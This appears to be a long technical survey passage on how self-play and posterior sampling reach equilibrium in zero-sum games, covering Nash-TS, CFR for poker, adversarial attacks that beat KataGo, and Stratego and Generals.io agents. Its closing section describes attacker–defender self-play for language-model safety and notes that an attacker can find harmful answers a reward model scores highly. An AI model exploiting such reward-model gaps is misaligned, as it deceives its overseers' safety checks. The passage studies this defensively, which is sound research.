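This theorem does not apply to players who sample whole games, because their strategies depend on what they have learned about the payoffs. For example, if they already know the payoffs of matching pennies, they play heads and tails with equal probability, whatever the opponent has played before.

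## When do posterior-sampled strategies converge to the equilibrium?

Players who sample whole games from their posteriors converge to an equilibrium if their samples become accurate wherever accuracy matters. The data for this must come from play. O'Donoghue and colleagues gave a counterexample in which an informed opponent withholds that data, but they noted that it does not rule out better results in self-play, where both players have the same information. Abe and colleagues have since proved that plain posterior sampling succeeds in coordinated self-play whenever a matrix game has a unique equilibrium. The known guarantees for Markov games require a modified prior and a helper used only to expose the main player's weaknesses.

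### Why a bad round may teach nothing

A lone learner who overrates a slot machine will play it, see what it pays and correct the estimate. Two players can be misled by one entry of the matrix and then land on a different one. This is why players who shared a draw could fail for ever in the earlier game with the hidden payoffs $s$ and $-s$. Their prior tied the two payoffs together, so a draw was wrong about both or neither. The same game with $s = 1$, where the equilibrium is top against left, shows what changes when the players hold separate beliefs about each entry:

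| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 0 |

A shared draw with both nonzero entries backwards still sends the players to bottom against right, where they learn nothing about either mistake.

A draw with only one mistaken entry tends to get corrected, because it leads the players to visit that entry often. Suppose top against right is correctly drawn as 1 and bottom against left is mistakenly drawn as 0.1. In the drawn game's mixed equilibrium, the row player uses bottom 91% of the time and the column player uses left 91% of the time, so they visit the mistaken entry with probability 83%.

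The players' choices are also statistically dependent. In the draw with two mistakes, the column player avoids left in exactly the rounds in which the row player is wrong about left. A proof therefore can't treat the column player's choice as independent of the row player's error, or assume that playing a row often reveals every entry in it.

### One draw for both players

In Abe and colleagues' Nash Thompson Sampling (Nash-TS) algorithm, one learner controls both players and knows the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the payoff noise.

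1. The learner observes every entry of the matrix once.
2. In each later round, it draws a value for every entry independently from a normal distribution. The mean is the entry's average payoff so far and the variance is $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of times it has seen the entry.
3. It computes an equilibrium $(x, y)$ of the drawn matrix, using a fixed rule to choose if there are several.
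4. It picks a row from $x$ and a column from $y$ independently, sees one noisy payoff and updates only that entry.

These normal distributions are the posterior for a flat prior, which treats all payoffs as equally plausible. Once the learner has seen every entry, it adds no bonus, penalty or minimum probability, and it does not need to know how long play will last.

With independent entries, draws that are wrong in only one place keep occurring, and these tend to correct themselves.

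For every fixed game with a unique equilibrium, Abe and colleagues proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{Gap}(x_t, y_t)\Big] \le C_{\text{mix}} \sqrt{T} + C_{\text{out}} \ln(eT) + C_0 ,$$

where the constants depend on the game and the noise. $C_{\text{mix}}$ is zero if the equilibrium is pure, so the total gap then grows only logarithmically. $C_{\text{out}}$ is zero if both players use all their actions in equilibrium.

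The Bayesian bound of Yueh and colleagues limits only the average Nash regret, which can be zero while both players do badly. This theorem limits the duality gap separately for each game, so good results in one game can't offset bad results in another. It also applies to the strategies the players use, not only to their averages. But it bounds a sum over rounds, so it does not guarantee a small gap in any particular late round.

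### How the proof divides the rounds

A unique equilibrium uses the same number of rows and columns, $d$. The core is the $d \times d$ block of entries where these rows and columns meet. Because the equilibrium is unique, there is a margin $\rho > 0$ such that if every drawn entry of the core is within $\rho$ of its true value, the core on its own has a single equilibrium, which plays each of the core's actions with at least some fixed probability $p > 0$. The proof bounds the regret from three kinds of round.

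In some rounds the draw is inaccurate, meaning that its error exceeds $\rho$ somewhere in the core. Such rounds would stop occurring if the players kept visiting the core, but nothing forces them to. Abe and colleagues showed that, whatever the players have observed, the chance of a draw that is accurate everywhere it matters stays above a fixed positive number. This is plausible because draws for an entry with few observations spread widely, so some land near the true value, while an entry with many observations has an average near the true value. An accurate draw sends the players to each core entry with probability at least $p^2$, so observations accumulate there and the expected number of inaccurate draws stays below a constant, however long the game is played.

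In most rounds the draw is accurate, and the players use the core's equilibrium, slightly distorted by the remaining errors. The gap is then at most $2/p$ times the expected error at the entry they visit. As in the proof for upper-confidence exploration, the errors at the visited entries add up to order $\sqrt{T}$. If the equilibrium is pure, the core is a single entry, and its equilibrium is the same whatever the payoff, so the gap in these rounds is zero.

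In the remaining rounds, the core is accurate but an action outside it looks profitable. Once every relevant entry has been observed about $\log T$ times, errors large enough to cause this are so rare that they account for a bounded number of rounds. In the other rounds of this kind, at least one relevant entry has been observed fewer times. If each of those rounds added an observation of such an entry, there could be only about $\log T$ of them, but the example above shows that the players may observe a different entry instead.

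Abe and colleagues got around this by comparing the probability of a draw that misleads the players in this way with the probability of a draw in which exactly one outside action looks slightly profitable and all the others look unprofitable. The second kind of draw makes the players try that action against the opponent's equilibrium actions often enough to have a good chance of correcting the error. The comparison is possible because the learner draws the entries independently. On average, the number of wasted rounds is therefore at most a constant multiple of the number of useful observations, and both are of order $\log T$.

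### The exact cost of a mixed equilibrium

The theorem's constants can be large, but Abe and colleagues also found the exact coefficient of $\sqrt{T}$ for long runs. We can compute it for any two-by-two game whose equilibrium is the even mix for both players, such as matching pennies, with noise of standard deviation 0.2.

1. After $s$ rounds, the players have seen each entry about $s/4$ times. The variance of each average is therefore $0.04 \cdot 4/s = 0.16/s$. The draw adds the same amount again, so the drawn entry has an error with variance $0.32/s$.
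2. The row player's loss depends on the errors in each column, averaged over its two rows. Each average has variance $0.16/s$, or standard deviation $0.4/\sqrt{s}$.
3. The opponent exploits the column with the larger error. The larger of two independent standard normal numbers is $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.564$ on average, so the row player's part of the gap is about $0.226/\sqrt{s}$. The column player's part is the same, which gives a gap of $0.451/\sqrt{s}$.
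4. Adding $1/\sqrt{s}$ over $T$ rounds gives about $2\sqrt{T}$, so the cumulative duality gap is about $0.90\sqrt{T}$.

After 100,000 rounds this is about 285, an average of 0.003 per round. The table applies the general formula to other equilibria, with the same noise and the same strategy for both players.

| Equilibrium strategy | Coefficient of $\sqrt{T}$ | Total gap after 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
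| Two actions, 1/2 each | 0.90 | 285 |
| Two actions, 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.96 | 303 |
| Three actions, 1/3 each | 1.66 | 524 |
| Three actions, 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 | 1.88 | 594 |

Unused actions do not affect the coefficient, so a game with 100 actions per player has the first row's coefficient if its equilibrium mixes evenly over two of them. The size of the payoffs doesn't affect it either. If all payoffs are ten times larger and the noise is unchanged, the same errors move the strategies only a tenth as far, but a departure of a given size from equilibrium loses ten times as much.

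Rarely used actions raise the coefficient because the players seldom see the payoffs of those actions. If each player has two actions and uses one of them only 1% of the time, the coefficient is about 4.5. The formula then takes a long time to become accurate, since both players use their rare action in the same round only about once in 10,000 rounds.

### How much better could another method do?

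Abe and colleagues proved two lower bounds. The first shows that no method can improve on the $\sqrt{T}$ rate in every game with a fully mixed equilibrium. In the games they used, each player picks one of $m$ numbers. The column player pays the row player a fixed amount if the numbers match, and the row player also collects a small unknown bonus that depends only on its own number. The column player should pick numbers with larger bonuses less often. After $T$ rounds, the players know each bonus only to within about $\sigma\sqrt{m/T}$. This error adds to the gap in every round, so the total gap is at least of order $\sigma\sqrt{mT \log m}$.

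For $m = 4$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and 100,000 rounds, the proven lower bound is only 0.02, while the Nash-TS formula gives 737 when the equilibrium is an even mix, so the bound is informative only about the rate. The hardest game may also change with $T$, so the bound doesn't exclude a method that eventually beats $\sqrt{T}$ in each fixed game.

The second lower bound concerns pure equilibria in games where each payoff is the sum of a row number and a column number. The difference in payoff between two actions is then the same whatever the opponent does, so both players face ordinary bandit problems. A method that does well in all these games must try an action that is worse than the best one by $\Delta$ about $(2\sigma^2/\Delta^2) \ln T$ times. With two actions per player, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, each player must try its worse action about 92 times in 100,000 rounds, and the total gap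 is about 18. The total gap of Nash-TS also grows logarithmically in these games, though with a larger proven constant.

### Experiments

Abe and colleagues tested Nash-TS on six games, with 100 trials of 100,000 rounds each and noise of 0.2. Three had a unique equilibrium, which was pure in one game, used all three actions in another, and used two of the three in the third. A fourth had several equilibria, and the other two had random payoffs with 25 and 50 actions per player.

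In all six games, Nash-TS had a smaller average cumulative gap than either the log-barrier method of Hait and colleagues, with its penalty tuned separately for each game, or upper-confidence exploration by both players, which was not tuned. It beat the log-barrier method by a wide margin when the equilibrium was pure or left an action unused, but the two were close when the equilibrium used every action. In the two games with a mixed equilibrium (the second and fourth rows of the table), the measured gap divided by $\sqrt{t}$ approached the predicted coefficient.

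The comparison is not entirely even. Nash-TS is given the noise level and needs one learner to control both players, while the log-barrier method can run as two separate programs. The analysis of the log-barrier method also assumes bounded payoffs, but the experiments used normal noise, which is unbounded.

Drawing payoffs at random instead of using their averages accounts for half the variance in the coefficient. Abe and colleagues also tested a greedy learner that plays the equilibrium of the averages, but its results varied much more from run to run. They attribute this to the learner committing too early to noisy first estimates.

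### A helper who looks for weaknesses

Nash-TS keeps a separate estimate for every entry, which is impossible in a Markov game with too many states to list. Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, instead start from a set of candidate value functions. Each candidate gives a value to every pair of actions in every state. In each episode, a main player and a helper, which they call the booster, do the following:

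1. The main player weights each candidate by how well it fits past play under Shapley's recursion. It multiplies the weight by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the value of the whole game according to that candidate, and draws one candidate.
2. It plays its side of the equilibrium that this candidate implies.
3. The booster sees the main player's policy. It draws its own candidate, with weights multiplied by $e^{-\lambda V'}$, where $V'$ is what the main player's policy would earn against a best response. It then plays the best response according to that candidate.
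4. Both players add the episode to their shared record.

The tilt towards high values comes from *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which found that standard posterior sampling does not choose optimistic models often enough, even with a single learner. In a game, the booster tilts towards low values instead, which makes it optimistic for itself.

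The earlier game, where top's payoff against left is an unknown $r$ equally likely to be 1 or −1, shows how the two tilts combine.

Suppose $\lambda = 10$. The value of the game is 0 if $r = 1$ and −1/2 if $r = -1$, so the main player favours $r = 1$ by $e^5$, or about 148 to 1, and almost always plays top. Against top, the booster favours $r = -1$ by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, so it plays left. The players therefore see $r$ in the first round in about 99% of runs, whether $r$ is 1 or −1.

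The proof divides the main player's shortfall against its most damaging opponent into two parts. If $V^*$ is the value of the game, $\mu$ the main player's policy, $\nu$ the booster's, and $V^{\mu,\dagger}$ what $\mu$ earns against a best response, then

$$V^* - V^{\mu,\dagger} = \big(V^* - V^{\mu,\nu}\big) + \big(V^{\mu,\nu} - V^{\mu,\dagger}\big) .$$

The main player's tilt controls the first part, and the booster's tilt controls the second, which would be zero if the booster found an exact best response. Both parts involve $V^{\mu,\nu}$, the value of the policies the players actually use, so the recorded episodes are relevant to both.

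This asymmetry gives a worst-case guarantee, whereas earlier guarantees for posterior sampling in Markov games held on average over a prior. For games whose payoffs and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, the main player's expected total shortfall over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps is of order $H^2 d \sqrt{T} \log(HT)$. This is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ than an earlier upper-confidence bound because the tilt applies once, to the value of the whole game, while the earlier method adds a bonus at every step.

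A tabular game has one feature for each combination of a state and one action per player. With ten steps, ten states and ten actions per player, $d$ is 1,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the average shortfall then falls to 1 after about $10^{10}$ episodes. A player can win at most 10 in an episode.

Xiong and colleagues know of no efficient way to draw from the tilted distribution in general. They also need to assume that one step of the recursion, applied to any candidate, always gives another candidate in the set. This is a strong assumption, and adding a candidate to make the set richer can break it.

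The coordination is demanding too, because the booster has to know the main player's policy before each episode. The guarantee does not cover the booster's policies, so the learner has to run the procedure again with the roles reversed to get a good policy for the other side.

### Sampling models and hidden states

Qiu and colleagues kept the tilted draws and the helper but sampled complete models of how the game moves from state to state. They assume only that the true model is among the candidates. With $N$ candidates and a uniform prior, the total duality gap over both runs is at most of order $\sqrt{D H T \log N}$, where $D$ measures how well a model that fits past episodes predicts new ones. Squaring $N$ doubles $\log N$, which raises the bound by a factor of about 1.4.

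This gap is measured for a pair of policies that never play each other. One comes from the run in which the row player is the main player and the other from the run with the roles reversed, and in both runs the main player faces a helper. The policies that the learner can output become good on average, but the helpers' policies during training may be far from equilibrium. Nash-TS, by contrast, bounds the gap of the strategies that play each other.

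Their method also works when the players see only imperfect signals of the state, provided the signals reveal enough about it. Their model assumes that both players receive the same signals and see each other's actions, so it does not cover poker, where each player holds private cards.

The same tilted sampling works without a helper against an opponent that the learner doesn't control. Nash regret is then at most of order $\sqrt{D H T \log N}$ whatever policies the opponent chooses, with a version of $D$ defined for arbitrary opponents. The bound holds for a fixed true game, so it covers an opponent who knows the game, against whom plain posterior sampling failed.

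### Forcing the players to explore

Xiang, Wang and Cai (2026), in *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games*, dealt with missing observations more directly. They wanted to estimate every payoff with a margin of error, which requires data on every entry. The posterior-sampling version of their algorithm draws a payoff matrix from the posterior and solves it with a small entropy penalty, which guarantees a single solution. It then moves each player's strategy to the nearest one that gives every action a probability of at least $\epsilon_t/m$, where $m$ is that player's number of actions.

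If the column player has $n$ actions, the players visit each entry with probability at least $\epsilon_t^2/(mn)$ in every round. After $t$ rounds, they have seen it at least about $t\epsilon_t^2/(mn)$ times, so the error in its estimate is at most of order $\sqrt{mn}/(\epsilon_t\sqrt{t})$. Forced exploration adds about $\epsilon_t$ to the duality gap in each round. The two terms shrink at the same rate if $\epsilon_t$ is about $t^{-1/4}$. The cumulative duality gap is then of order $\sqrt{mn}\,T^{3/4}$, up to logarithms, with high probability, even if the game has several equilibria.

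$T^{3/4}$ is much worse than $\sqrt{T}$. At 100,000 rounds, the first is 5,623 and the second is 316. The first part of the bound may be pessimistic, since it counts only the forced visits and players usually see the important entries far more often. But exploration does add regret if the equilibrium leaves actions unused. Suppose each player has ten actions, the equilibrium is pure and every other action earns 0.5 less. With $\epsilon_t = t^{-1/4}$, the minimum probabilities alone add about 6,700 to the regret over 100,000 rounds. If both players mix over all their actions, the minimum soon has no effect.

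Xiang and colleagues proved the same rate for games whose payoffs depend on information that both players see before each round. One application was a pricing game between two hotels, where the payoffs depended on the length of stay, the party size and how early the guest booked. Their main simulations tested an upper-confidence version and one that explores at random, but not the posterior-sampling version.

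### Separate samplers and several equilibria

The proof for Nash-TS relies on one draw setting both strategies. It does not cover the samplers described earlier that model only their own payoffs or the opponent's habits, or two programs that share a record but draw separately. If separate draws also converge to a unique equilibrium, the coefficient of $\sqrt{T}$ should be the same. The duality gap is the sum of a term that depends only on the row player's strategy and one that depends only on the column player's, so its average does not depend on whether their errors are linked. It remains to show that players drawing separately visit the right entries often enough.

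Games with several equilibria pose a different problem. In the fourth of Abe and colleagues' test games, the column player mixes evenly at equilibrium, and the row player can use any mixture of (0.7, 0.3, 0) and roughly (0.86, 0, 0.14). A tiny error in the draw can make one of these the row player's only equilibrium strategy in the drawn game. The row player may therefore keep switching between its second and third actions however much it has learned, so there is no fixed core whose entries are sure to get a steady share of visits. Nash-TS still had the smallest gap in that game, but Abe and colleagues left a proof for such games to future work.

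The theorem covers almost all games with continuously distributed random payoffs, since their equilibrium is unique. But a game with a unique equilibrium can be very close to one with several, in which case the margin $\rho$ is tiny and the theorem's constants can be very large. The $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee therefore holds for each game separately, with no single constant for all games of a given size.

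## Does self-play with neural networks reach equilibrium in practice?

Most of the guarantees so far apply to learners that store a number for every state and action. Poker programs that do this have come measurably close to equilibrium. In larger games, developers store strategies in neural networks instead and usually judge the result by how often it wins. A program can beat the best human players and still be very far from equilibrium.

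### How poker programs split up regret

A poker player doesn't see the opponent's cards, so they can't tell apart positions that differ only in those cards. A group of such positions is called an information set, and a strategy gives the probability of each action in every information set. Poker is in principle still a matrix game, with one row for each plan that specifies an action in every information set, but the matrix is enormous. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) note in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that a toy game with six cards and 288 information sets has more than $10^{86}$ such plans.

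Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which dates from 2007, avoids the matrix by running a separate regret-matching learner at every information set. Each learner needs a payoff for each of its actions. For action $a$ at information set $I$, CFR uses

$$v(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}(h)\, u(h,a) ,$$

where $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to position $h$, and $u(h,a)$ is what the player then earns on average by taking $a$ and following its current strategy afterwards.

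One example is Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in 1 and receives a card. Suppose the first player holds the queen and passes, and the second player bets 1 more. The first player must then call or fold. Suppose also that the second player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack half the time.

1. The first player holds the queen and the second the king in 1/6 of deals, and the second player always bets, so this position has weight 1/6. The jack position has weight 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12.
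2. Calling loses 2 to the king and wins 2 from the jack, which gives −2/6 + 2/12 = −1/6.
3. Folding loses 1 either way, which gives −1/6 − 1/12 = −1/4.

Calling is better by 1/12, so this learner shifts towards calling. If the second player bluffed a third of the time, the two actions would be equally good.

The weights leave out the first player's own probability of passing with a queen, so the learner gets full feedback even if the player currently never passes. The player can then use the learner's strategy if passing later becomes attractive. A player's external regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the regrets at its information sets, counting negative ones as zero. If every learner has sublinear regret, so does each player, and the players' average strategies approach equilibrium. At each information set, the average must weight each round by the player's own probability of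 reaching that set in that round.

### What it took to solve limit hold'em

In 2015, Bowling and colleagues first reported applying this method to two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ information sets after removing symmetries. Their version, CFR+, uses regret matching plus. It ran for 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

Bowling and colleagues measured the exploitability of their program, Cepheus. Exploitability is the amount a best-responding opponent would win on average if it played each side half the time, and it equals half the duality gap. For Cepheus it was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. Someone who played the best response for 12 hours a day over 70 years would play about 61 million hands and still have a 1-in-20 chance of not being ahead,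 because of luck. Bowling and colleagues therefore call the game "essentially weakly solved".

The standard bound for CFR grows with the number of information sets, so it guarantees nothing useful for a game of this size after so few iterations. Bowling and colleagues also used the players' current strategies instead of the averages, because the averages turned out to be more exploitable. No theorem guarantees that convergence will be this fast or that the current strategies will be less exploitable than the averages.

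Cepheus also let researchers compare how exploitable older poker programs were with how badly they did in matches. The table gives both in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

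The 2009 program was much more exploitable than the 2008 one but did slightly better in matches. Near-equilibrium opponents don't try to exploit weaknesses. In matching pennies, for example, a player who mixes heads and tails evenly wins nothing on average from one who always shows heads.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) report more recent measurements in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They wrote software that computes exact exploitability in games with millions of information sets, including phantom tic-tac-toe, where players can't see each other's marks. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses a turn. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The table shows exploitability after 512 iterations.

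| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | Best newer variant of CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt dark hex (3×3) | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0006 |

The best variants either discount old regrets or add a forecast to regret matching+. They need far fewer iterations than fictitious play, but every iteration goes through the whole game.

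### Training against more than the latest opponent

Go and Stratego are too large to search exhaustively, so developers train a neural network by reinforcement learning on sampled games. In plain self-play, the opponent is a copy of the current network. If the game has a rock-paper-scissors structure, training can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new version beats the last, so training seems to be making progress, although an opponent who noticed the current version's strategy could always beat it.

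Population methods keep earlier opponents in play. Neural fictitious self-play trains each new policy against an average of the past ones. The double oracle method instead treats the existing policies as the actions of a small matrix game, solves that game, and adds a best response to the solution. In rock-paper-scissors, it works like this:

1. Both players start with only rock, and the best response is paper.
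2. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium is always to play paper, and the best response is scissors.
3. With all three available, the equilibrium is the even mix, and no new action beats it.

Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in 2017. The method uses reinforcement learning to train approximate best responses to mixtures of the opponents' existing policies. The league used to train AlphaStar, a program that reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II, also included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

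These methods can take a lot of computation because each new member of the population requires a full run of reinforcement learning. In Daskalakis and Pan's game of matching numbers from 1 to $n$, the only equilibrium uses every number, so double oracle can't finish until the population contains all $n$. A large game may need far more distinct policies than is practical to train.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

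Plain self-play can leave exploitable weaknesses even in Go, where neither player needs to randomise to play optimally because both see the whole board. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns mostly by plain self-play and far surpasses human professionals. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that beat it in most games.

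Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an adversary to play against it. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and it used KataGo's predicted moves when it searched ahead. It trained against early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. After the researchers blocked this strategy, a second adversary learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounded and captured.

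This cyclic attack won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training the adversary that uses it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs. Human experts can learn to use the attack, which also works on other Go programs.

A successful attack gives a lower bound on exploitability. If the players take each colour equally often, the average value of the game is 0. An attacker that wins 97% of games then gets an average payoff of 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. By this measure, KataGo was nearly as far from equilibrium as a player can be, even though it was stronger than any human.

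KataGo had little chance to learn how to judge rings of stones because it trained against copies of itself, which rarely built them. This failure differs from rock-paper-scissors cycling. In the tabular methods, a learner's regret covers every action at every decision point, including those it avoids, but a network that learns from sampled games gets data only from positions that occur in those games.

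Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for KataGo by training new adversaries against each defended program. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which starts a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions with cyclic groups. The second was nine rounds of training in which the defender trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved defender. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design caused the weakness.

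| Defended program | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Offers KataGo a bad exchange of stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
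| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. With more search, the December 2023 network also cut the cyclic attack's win rate from 65% to 27%, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*. But every defended program could still be beaten, with much less computation than the defenders had used in training.

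The nine rounds resemble a small population method. The final defender beat all eight earlier adversaries, so training was not cycling. The defender had learned to stop particular attacks without learning the general rule about rings that amateurs pick up easily. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, since an opponent that plays the same way gives a network little reason to explore. They suggest that PSRO or the regularised method used for Stratego might find such weaknesses during training, but did not test this. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so it is unclear how vulnerable KataGo's 2026 networks are.

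### Damping the cycles

Regularisation is a cheaper answer to cycling than a population. Magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues published in 2023, updates a player's strategy $x_t$ at each decision point to

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \sum_a x(a) \left[ q(a) - \alpha \ln \frac{x(a)}{\rho(a)} - \frac{1}{\eta} \ln \frac{x(a)}{x_t(a)} \right] .$$

Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$. The second term pulls the strategy towards a fixed reference $\rho$, usually the uniform strategy, and the third limits the size of each step.

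The balance between $\alpha$ and $\eta$ determines whether play settles. In matching pennies with a uniform reference, a short calculation shows that, near the equilibrium, each step multiplies the squared distance to it by about

$$\frac{1 + \eta^2}{(1 + \alpha\eta)^2} .$$

The numerator comes from the outward spiral of plain gradient steps, and the denominator comes from the damping. The distance shrinks only if $\alpha$ is more than about half of $\eta$. After 100 steps with $\eta = 0.1$, the distance falls to 0.23 times its starting value if $\alpha = 0.2$, but grows by 35% if $\alpha = 0.02$.

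But a larger regularisation penalty usually makes the players settle further from the true equilibrium, so developers start with a large penalty and large steps and reduce both together. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that the best iterate of one policy-gradient method approaches the equilibrium of the regularised game.

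Rudolph and colleagues noticed that ordinary policy-gradient methods already contain similar terms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard single-agent algorithm, rewards randomness through an entropy bonus and limits the size of each update. They compared PPO and two similar methods, including magnetic mirror descent, with four specialised algorithms for games with hidden information. They tried 50 settings of every algorithm on five games, then reran the best five settings with new random seeds, for 7,000 runs in total.

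The three general methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal. Neural fictitious self-play and DeepMind's regularised method matched them in a few cases. PSRO did poorly in most games, though it sometimes found an equilibrium in a version of dark hex where the first player can always win without randomising. The general methods worked best with an entropy bonus of 0.05 to 0.2, while the defaults in popular software range from 0 to 0.01. Earlier researchers who used the defaults may therefore have underrated the general methods.

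Rudolph and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because four of the five games are similar, they tested only one algorithm from each specialised family, and longer training might change the ranking. None of the networks was close to equilibrium by the standards of tabular methods. In a separate check, magnetic mirror descent had an estimated exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex, more than 300 times the best tabular figures. An exploitability of 0.14 means that a best-responding opponent would win about 57% of games if there were no draws. However, the networks had learned from only 10 million sampled steps, and exploitability was still falling when training stopped.

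### Stratego and Generals.io

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em. Poker methods that track every hidden possibility don't scale to that many. DeepNash, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, used regularised self-play without search. It adds a penalty for deviating from a reference strategy, trains until play settles, then repeats with the resulting strategy as the new reference. Each round settles on a strategy closer to an equilibrium of the original game.

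DeepMind (2022) said DeepNash's style of play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which makes it very hard to exploit. The evidence was a top-three ranking on Gravon, an online Stratego site, where DeepNash won 42 of 50 games. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that the strongest players had mostly left Gravon by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and the losses included games against most of the top-ranked players it met.

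Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, a rival to DeepNash, so they have an interest in this comparison, but their own test was harder. Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history. He knew the program would not adapt to him, and he earned an extra $100 for each win. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Training it cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

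Ataraxos uses the damped self-play described above, reducing regularisation and step sizes together over training. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the regularisation too quickly, the network improved fast at first, then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. During a game, a second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and Ataraxos plays out possible continuations before making one more damped update to its strategy. Without the update's penalty for departing from the trained network, the program's Elo rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, because the search found moves that exploited quirks of its own network but failed against other opponents.

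The results measure strength, not exploitability. Niemeijer's 20 games are better evidence than an anonymous online match, since he had time and money to look for a weakness. He also played two series of 50 games in Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego. He lost the first to the network alone by 26 wins to 21, and the second to the version with search by 31 to 14, although by then he knew the program's style. But games against professionals did not expose KataGo's weakness, which only a dedicated adversary found. Sokota and colleagues have released their code, so others can train such an adversary against Ataraxos.

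Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) simplified training further in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Generals.io is a strategy game in which players expand across a grid and try to capture a hidden enemy base. The agent learned using PPO with an entropy bonus. It played only against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ladder. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18.

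The agent that played was an exponential moving average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training iterations. Once training was under way, it beat the current network by 65 Elo points on average, or about 59% of games. Averaging weights doesn't generally average strategies, but these networks came from nearby training iterations. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average also retains skills against opponents that the current network no longer meets. It would then roughly approximate playing the average strategy, with little extra computation. They did not train an adversary against it either.

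### Attackers and defenders made of language models

Developers have also begun to use self-play to make language models safer. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) studies a game in which an attacker writes a prompt and a defender answers it. A reward model scores the exchange from −1 to 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. One network plays both roles and learns by reinforcement learning as it plays, so each role faces an opponent that keeps changing.

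The paper proves that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe response to any prompt. The proof assumes that a bare refusal scores 0, so a defender can guarantee a score of 0 by always refusing. The value of the game is therefore at least 0, and an equilibrium defender scores at least that value on average against every attacker. "Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker that finds a harmful answer the reward model scores highly.

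In its pure form, this game is easier than rock-paper-scissors in that the defender doesn't need to randomise. It sees the prompt before it answers, so its best answer to one prompt doesn't depend on which others the attacker might have sent. The difficulty is coverage, as in Go. The attacker has to find the prompts the defender handles badly, and training on those prompts must not make the defender worse on others.

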